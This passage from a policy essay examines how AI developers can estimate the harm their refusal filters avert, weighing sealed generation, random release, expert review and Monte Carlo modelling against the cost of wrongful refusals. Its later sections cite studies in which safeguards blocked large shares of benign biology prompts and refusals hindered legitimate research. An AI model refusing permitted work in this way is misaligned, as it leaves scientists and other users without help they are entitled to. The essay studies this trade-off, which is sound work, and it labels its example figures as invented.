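A developer could have the model answer refused requests on an isolated computer and let only experts see the answers, which might be called sealed generation. This is a safer version of Choe and colleagues' proposal that vendors reveal some withheld answers. Suppose experts grade 1,000 of these answers and conclude that 950 contain nothing the user couldn't have found just as easily elsewhere. Refusing those 950 requests probably averted almost no misuse. At most about 5% of refusals could then have averted harm, or 6.5% after allowing for sampling error.

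The true figure could be thousands of times lower, because grading an answer doesn't show who asked for it or whether they would have acted on it and succeeded. The limit can also be too low if several harmless-looking answers add up to a dangerous one. The answers have to come from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which may be more or less capable than the public one. The developer must also guard and eventually delete a collection of dangerous text.

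Reviewers can learn almost as much from sealed generation of a joke as from releasing it, because most of the harm is in the words. Sealed generation is unsuitable for sexual images of real people, since making the image already wrongs the person shown and may be illegal. Reviewers should judge those requests from the text of the request alone.

Stand-in tasks can't show how many users mean harm. Decoys can't show whether people would have finished what they started, and they deceive people without their consent. Giving users who seem suspicious an answer with deliberate mistakes would be reckless for anything physical, because a wrong instruction can injure the user or the neighbours.

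Wider access for verified professionals is more promising. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic offers life scientists its Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. The company can ask these users for consent and contact them months later, which is hard with anonymous users. If more people qualified than it could admit at once, it could choose at random who got access first and compare their progress with that of the people still waiting. This would measure how much the refusals held back scientists' work, and perhaps how often accidents happened.

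Answering dangerous requests only from verified users wouldn't measure the harm rate among all refused users, because verification is meant to keep out the people who would raise that rate. Even if 10,000 verified scientists caused no harm, this would be no evidence about everyone else.

A developer can also loosen its filter in stages, starting with requests it already considers benign. This is easier to defend than random release because the developer believes each new answer is safe. As with any filter change, the developer should start with a random group of accounts so that it can compare them fairly with the rest.

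The developer also needs to write a stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at the first harm it learns of. If it learns of a share s of all harms, an average of 1/s harms will have occurred by then, plus any that happen before the news arrives. That average is two harms if it learns of half of them and a hundred if it learns of one in a hundred. No stopping rule can prevent the first harm, so gradual loosening is no safer than random release for requests where one harm would be a catastrophe.

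### Reading refused conversations

Having experts review refused requests puts no strangers at risk, but most of the people whose messages they read will have done nothing wrong. Some will have written about an illness, an abusive partner or thoughts of suicide. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* compares national guidelines on when researchers may proceed without participants' consent. The guidelines commonly require that the risk be minimal and the research not harm people's welfare or rights. Australia's also require that there be no known or likely reason to think participants would have refused. Someone who asked about a lab result might not mind an expert reading the blocked question with the name removed, but someone who confided in a chatbot about self-harm might mind very much.

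The simplest safeguard is to tell users that reviewers may read refused requests and let them opt out. But people with something to hide are probably more likely to opt out, which would bias the estimate. Suppose the users behind 10% of refused requests opt out, and experts judge 4% of the remaining requests to be harmful. The harmful share of all refused requests could then be from 3.6%, if none of the excluded requests are harmful, to 13.6%, if all of them are. That loss of precision seems acceptable for a study of ordinary health questions. For weapons requests, where the potential harm is greater, a developer has a stronger case for refusing opt-outs, provided that it tells users clearly beforehand.

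Removing personal details has a similar drawback. A reviewer who sees only the blocked message learns less about the user's private life, but may miss an earlier message explaining why the user asked. As a compromise, the developer can show the blocked message first and the rest of the conversation only if the reviewer can't decide without it. Reviewers also need to know in advance what to do if they find a credible threat, because once they have read one, the developer can no longer claim it didn't know.

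### Who should approve these studies?

The Belmont Report states that any activity with an element of research should undergo review. In practice, companies can often avoid review. Meyer and colleagues note that projects like the hospital checklist often count as "quality improvement", which exempts them from the federal rules on ethics review and consent. A developer could easily describe a random release as routine testing of its filter.

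An ordinary ethics board might not help much anyway. The bioethicist Seema Shah explains in UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that these boards are meant to protect research subjects, not third parties, so "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. The US office that oversees research protections held a workshop on whether the boards should have a role in protecting bystanders (OHRP, 2021). Shah and her co-authors want the agencies that fund vaccine trials to take the lead on these risks, but a company that pays for its own experiment has no funding agency to do so.

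Steel argues that researchers in a democracy usually have the community's permission already if they follow its laws. This is less convincing for random release, because lawmakers have barely considered it. Until they do, a developer could reasonably approve its own tests of harsh jokes, and an ethics board with a privacy specialist could approve reviews of refused conversations. Any study that might hurt people who don't use the company's products should need approval from an independent panel that includes experts in the relevant harm and someone appointed to speak for bystanders. The panel should see the results as they arrive and be able to end the study, since the developer earns money from answered requests and may be slow to conclude that it should answer fewer.

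## How can the partial answers be combined into one estimate?

No single method described so far can measure harm averted when the harm is rare and happens out of sight. A developer can estimate it by breaking it into steps, finding a range for each step and multiplying the ranges. The first section used a single value for each step. Ranges show how uncertain the result is and can change the decision.

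### A million invented refusals

Suppose a filter refuses a million requests for help with computer security, and the harm in question is a break-in that costs its victim $1 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request comes from someone with harmful intent | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Random review, investigations |
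| It leads to an attempt, given intent and an answer | 3.3% | 10% | 30% | Decoys, expert judgement |
| The attempt succeeds, given an answer | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | Uplift trials |
| Share of this harm that happens anyway after a refusal | 0% | 40% | 80% | Control groups, expert judgement |

For each of the first three inputs, the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between the low and high values. An error by a given factor is equally likely in either direction, so intent is as likely to be above 3% as below a third of 1%. For the last input, every value from 0% to 80% is equally likely. The central value of 40% comes from the example in the first section.

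Multiplying the central values gives 10 break-ins per million requests if the system answers. Four of them would happen anyway, so refusing averts six.

Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives a range of 0.07 to 1,500 break-ins per million if answered. This is too wide, because all three inputs would have to be near the same extreme at once. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a better range. A computer draws a value for each input, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times:

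| Per million refused requests | Central values multiplied | Median of the simulation | Average of the simulation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if answered | 10 | 10 | 53 | 0.5–200 |
| Harm averted | 6 | 5.5 | 32 | 0.25–120 |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how much an AI assistant adds to yearly risk. It acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false but argues that they can all be made conservative. Conservative assumptions are sensible when a developer wants to show that a system is safe, but in an estimate their errors multiply. If each of three inputs is three times too high, the product is 27 times too high.

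### Why central values mislead

The average is five times the central estimate because the inputs are skewed. For example, the intent input could plausibly be nine percentage points above its central value, but it can't be even one point below it. Draws with several high inputs pull the average up, and the top 5% of draws account for more than half of it. About four-fifths of the draws are below the average.

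Multiplying central values can give the right average but hide a large chance of a result near zero. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show this with a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting each factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or about 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. When the researchers drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. Similarly, an estimate of the harm a filter averts can have a high average even if there is a good chance that the filter averts almost none.

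Multiplying averages also gives too low an estimate when the same people have high rates at several steps. Suppose novices send 9,000 of 10,000 malicious requests. Of these, 5% lead to an attempted break-in, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Skilled attackers send the other 1,000, with rates of 55% and 10%. Across all 10,000 requests, the average chance of an attempt is 10% and the average chance of success is 1.1%, so multiplying the averages gives about 11 break-ins. The true number is about 55, nearly all by the skilled attackers. An uplift trial with typical volunteers would therefore give the wrong success rate for this calculation, even if it were well run.

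The developer's errors may be correlated too. If it has underestimated how many users mean harm, it may also have underestimated how determined they are. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the first three inputs, the central estimate of harm if answered stays at 10 per million, but the average rises from 53 to more than 200.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, found a similar interaction in a model of epidemics that individuals or very small groups might cause on purpose. The model starts from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. That figure would stay below 10,000 if the only change were that about 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work. It would stay below 33,000 if the only change were that one graduate in a million were willing to try each year. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. Both could easily happen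 at once, since people may be more willing to try once they think it will work.

### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows which input is responsible for most of the uncertainty. One way to do it is to fix each input at its central value in turn, as if the developer had learned it exactly, and see how much the range narrows:

| Input the developer learns exactly | 90% range for harm averted, per million |
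|---|---|
| None | 0.25–120 |
| Intent | 0.7–44 |
| Success | 0.4–78 |
| Attempt | 0.3–100 |
| Share that happens anyway | 0.3–120 |

Here the developer should study intent first, for example by investigating a random sample of accounts. Another uplift trial would help less. This ranking depends on the developer's starting ranges, so it could differ for another kind of harm.

The uncertainty in Righetti's model comes mainly from how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. Public records are a poor guide to intent. They contain about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. This difference alone changes the final estimate by a factor of about 30.

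### Asking experts

Researchers cannot observe some of these steps. For example, they cannot run a trial to find out how many people who want to attack a hospital's network would do so if a chatbot helped them. For these steps, they use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting informed guesses.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a typical procedure for collecting estimates from experts. The researchers write precise questions and give the experts practice in judging their own uncertainty. Each expert then gives a most likely value and a range. The experts discuss their reasons while skilled forecasters question them, and then estimate again. Finally, the researchers combine the answers. Modeling one kind of attack can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative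 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help in one attack scenario, and AI models produced estimates for the other scenarios.

Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They do this separately for attackers who use little or no AI and for attackers with AI. In each run of the simulation, they take all the values from the same expert, which preserves some of the correlation between inputs, such as when an expert is pessimistic about all of them. They don't model the likelihood that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers, and they warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few attacks do most of the damage.

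### What experts expect from safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The question was how likely such an epidemic would be in 2028 under various conditions. The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

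| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. But that reduction can't all be attributed to refusals, because the experts judged several measures together. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening could stop someone who was refused by one AI model but got help from another.

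The experts expected some of this to happen later than it did. Most thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Experts can also overestimate what AI will help people do. In a later survey of 77 forecasters about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, so expertise in virology evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting how novices will perform.

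### Are such forecasts worth using?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI shouldn't guide public policy because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, and no reliable theory to use instead. A forecaster's track record doesn't solve this. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a number below 1%, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts, scored by the same rule, to be 95% sure that the first would have the better score. Someone could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1% and still keep an excellent record for life.

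The framing of a question can also greatly change the answers. When a forecasting tournament's organisers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When the organisers gave examples of rare events and asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the same group's median was 1 in 15 million. Experts may be less affected by framing, but a developer should still ask its experts the question in both forms and compare their answers.

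Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future anyway, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Giving a number makes the disagreement visible, and the number can be changed as evidence arrives. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points to its forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while news articles contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for giving numbers, but it doesn't answer the objection about rare events, because forecasters can learn much more from an invasion with a 34% chance than from an attack with a one-in-a-million chance.

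Forecasters respond to evidence about individual steps. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecasts moved much closer together. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity.

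Narayanan and Kapoor object less to private use of forecasts, and allow that they may help companies. A developer deciding how strict to make a filter has to assume something about rare harms anyway. Writing the assumption down as a range, where others can criticise it, is better than leaving it implicit in the filter's threshold. Elicitation is also more trustworthy for a narrow step, such as how many refused users would switch to another model, than for the overall chance of a catastrophe.

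### When does refusing pay?

The cost-benefit rule for Claude's 1,000 imagined users can be restated for a whole filter. Let L be the loss from one harm, c the cost of refusing someone who meant no harm, and a the chance that a refusal averts the harm. Since nearly everyone refused is harmless, refusing pays when

a × L > c, or a > c/L

In the invented example, L is $1 million. If a wrongful refusal costs $1, then L is a million times c, and refusing pays when it averts more than one break-in per million requests. The decision changes with c:

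| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Break-ins a filter must avert, per million | Decision using central values (6 averted) | Decision using the average (32 averted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $10 | 10 | Answer | Refuse |
| $50 | 50 | Answer | Answer |

A developer that wants to minimise total expected losses should use the average. At a cost of $10, multiplying central values would lead it to the wrong choice. But the average depends heavily on the highest draws, so before accepting this result, the developer should check whether an intent rate near 10% is realistic.

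In the example, only about one refusal in 30,000 prevents a break-in, yet refusing is worthwhile if it costs $1 or $10. A low harm rate therefore doesn't prove that a filter refuses too much.

The harm rate can be far lower still when the harm is an epidemic. Suppose refusals account for a tenth of the safeguards' effect in Williams and colleagues' survey, and AI companies refuse 100 million relevant requests a year. Refusals would then prevent one epidemic per 118 billion requests. Since each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, they would prevent about 85 deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, the value Righetti uses, each refusal would be worth about $7. The tenth and the 100 million are invented, so the $7 only illustrates the method.

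L must also be an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Most of the estimates that Righetti compares put the average death toll of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Developers should apply the threshold to each type of request separately. Suppose 100,000 of the million refusals prevent 30 of the 32 break-ins. The other 900,000 prevent only two, or about 2.2 per million. If a wrongful refusal costs $10, the filter as a whole is worth having, but the developer should still answer those 900,000 requests.

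### Who pays for wrongful refusals?

This calculation is weak because developers rarely measure c. The same problem arises outside AI refusals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes slowing bulk submissions to institutions such as patent offices and courts. It acknowledges that this would be justified only if the harm avoided exceeded the burden on honest applicants, and that nobody has estimated either.

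Some tests of AI models give equal weight to both kinds of error. *CyberDualEval* (2026) adds the share of safe requests answered to the share of risky requests refused and subtracts one, so refusing another percentage point of safe requests lowers the score as much as answering another percentage point of risky ones. If one request in 10,000 is risky, this weighting implies that answering a risky request is about 10,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If half are risky, the two errors are treated as equally bad. The score is useful for comparing models, but a developer also needs the base rate and c/L to decide where to set a filter.

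Safeguards can also score well while placing a large burden on benign users. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), two sets of safeguards on a Claude Opus model intervened on all 47 dual-use biology prompts, but also on 45% and 49% of similar benign prompts. Both were selective enough to pass one test, but the study rejected them because of the burden on benign users.

These burdens fall mostly on particular groups. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found substantial refusal rates for routine biology tasks and concludes that they hinder legitimate research. Refusing 200 people once each may cause 200 small annoyances, but refusing one laboratory 200 times may end a project, which could be far more than 200 times as bad as a single refusal. An average value of c hides this difference, and the laboratory isn't compensated for what it loses to a filter that protects everyone else.

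Developers could estimate c by asking a random sample of refused users what they did instead and how long it took. Verified scientists could report delays over several months. For each type of request, a developer could also record how useful it is to legitimate users and how often they need it, two of the factors in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). Falling back to a weaker model lowers c, since the user still gets an answer, but it may also lower the harm averted, so the developer has to measure both effects.

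### The methods compared

| Method | What it estimates | Main bias | Harms it suits | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of answered requests | Harm rate among answered requests, and bounds for refused ones | Refused requests are probably more dangerous | Harm visible in the output | Some loss of privacy |
| Comparing filter settings | Harm if answered, for requests that only the stricter setting refuses | Reveals nothing about requests that every setting refuses | Visible harm near the filter's threshold | The looser setting may cause harm |
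| Red-team tests | How well safeguards separate harmful from benign prompts | Testers choose the prompts | Any, including catastrophes | Low if the results stay secure |
| Random review | Share of refused requests that look harmful | Text is a poor guide to intent | Any that experts can recognise | Strangers read private messages |
| Random release | Harm if answered | Misses harm the developer can't see | Minor, visible and repairable harm | People may get hurt |
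| Following refused users | What users do next on the same service | Users who go elsewhere seem to have given up | Repeated misuse of one service | Surveillance of mostly harmless people |
| Uplift trials | Change in the chance of success | Volunteers and safe tasks differ from attackers and attacks | Skilled tasks with a safe substitute | Low if the task is harmless |
| Expert elicitation | Steps no study can observe | Shared errors and unstable small probabilities | Rare catastrophes | Low, but guesses may look like data |

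Using two methods for the same step helps most when their biases differ. For intent, counting confirmed malicious accounts gives a minimum, while reviewing a random sample often gives a figure that is too high. If the two figures are close, the true one probably lies in the narrow range between them, which neither method could show alone.

### What a developer should publish

Developers should publish the share of refused requests that break their rules separately from their estimate of harm averted, because a single "accuracy" figure makes the two easy to confuse.

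The denominator should be the number of distinct refused requests, counting repeated attempts once, and should be calculated separately for each type of request and each version of the filter. It should include refusals by the model, blocks by a safety classifier and fallbacks, with a separate count for each. Developers should also report the number of accounts affected and the total number of requests, so that readers can see whether the inconvenience is spread across many people or concentrated among a few.

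A developer should give the average and a 90% range for harm averted, and label each input as measured, elicited or assumed. It should choose its definitions before it sees the results, and report which input contributes most to the uncertainty. It should also give its estimate of c, broken down by the groups affected. Some details could help attackers find gaps in a filter, so the developer could show those only to an outside auditor.

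Companies have some way to go. Gupta and colleagues note that no company's model report met the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A useful report on refusals could nevertheless be short. With invented figures, it might read:

In October, our cybersecurity filter refused 1 million distinct requests from 300,000 accounts, out of 400 million requests. Experts read a random sample of 3,000 refusals and judged that 4% broke our rules (95% range 3.4% to 4.8%). We estimate that refusing prevented 32 serious break-ins per million requests on average (90% range 0.25 to 120). The success rate comes from a trial, and the other inputs are expert judgements. Uncertainty about intent contributes most to the range. We estimate that a wrongful refusal costs a student about $1 and a security professional about $50.
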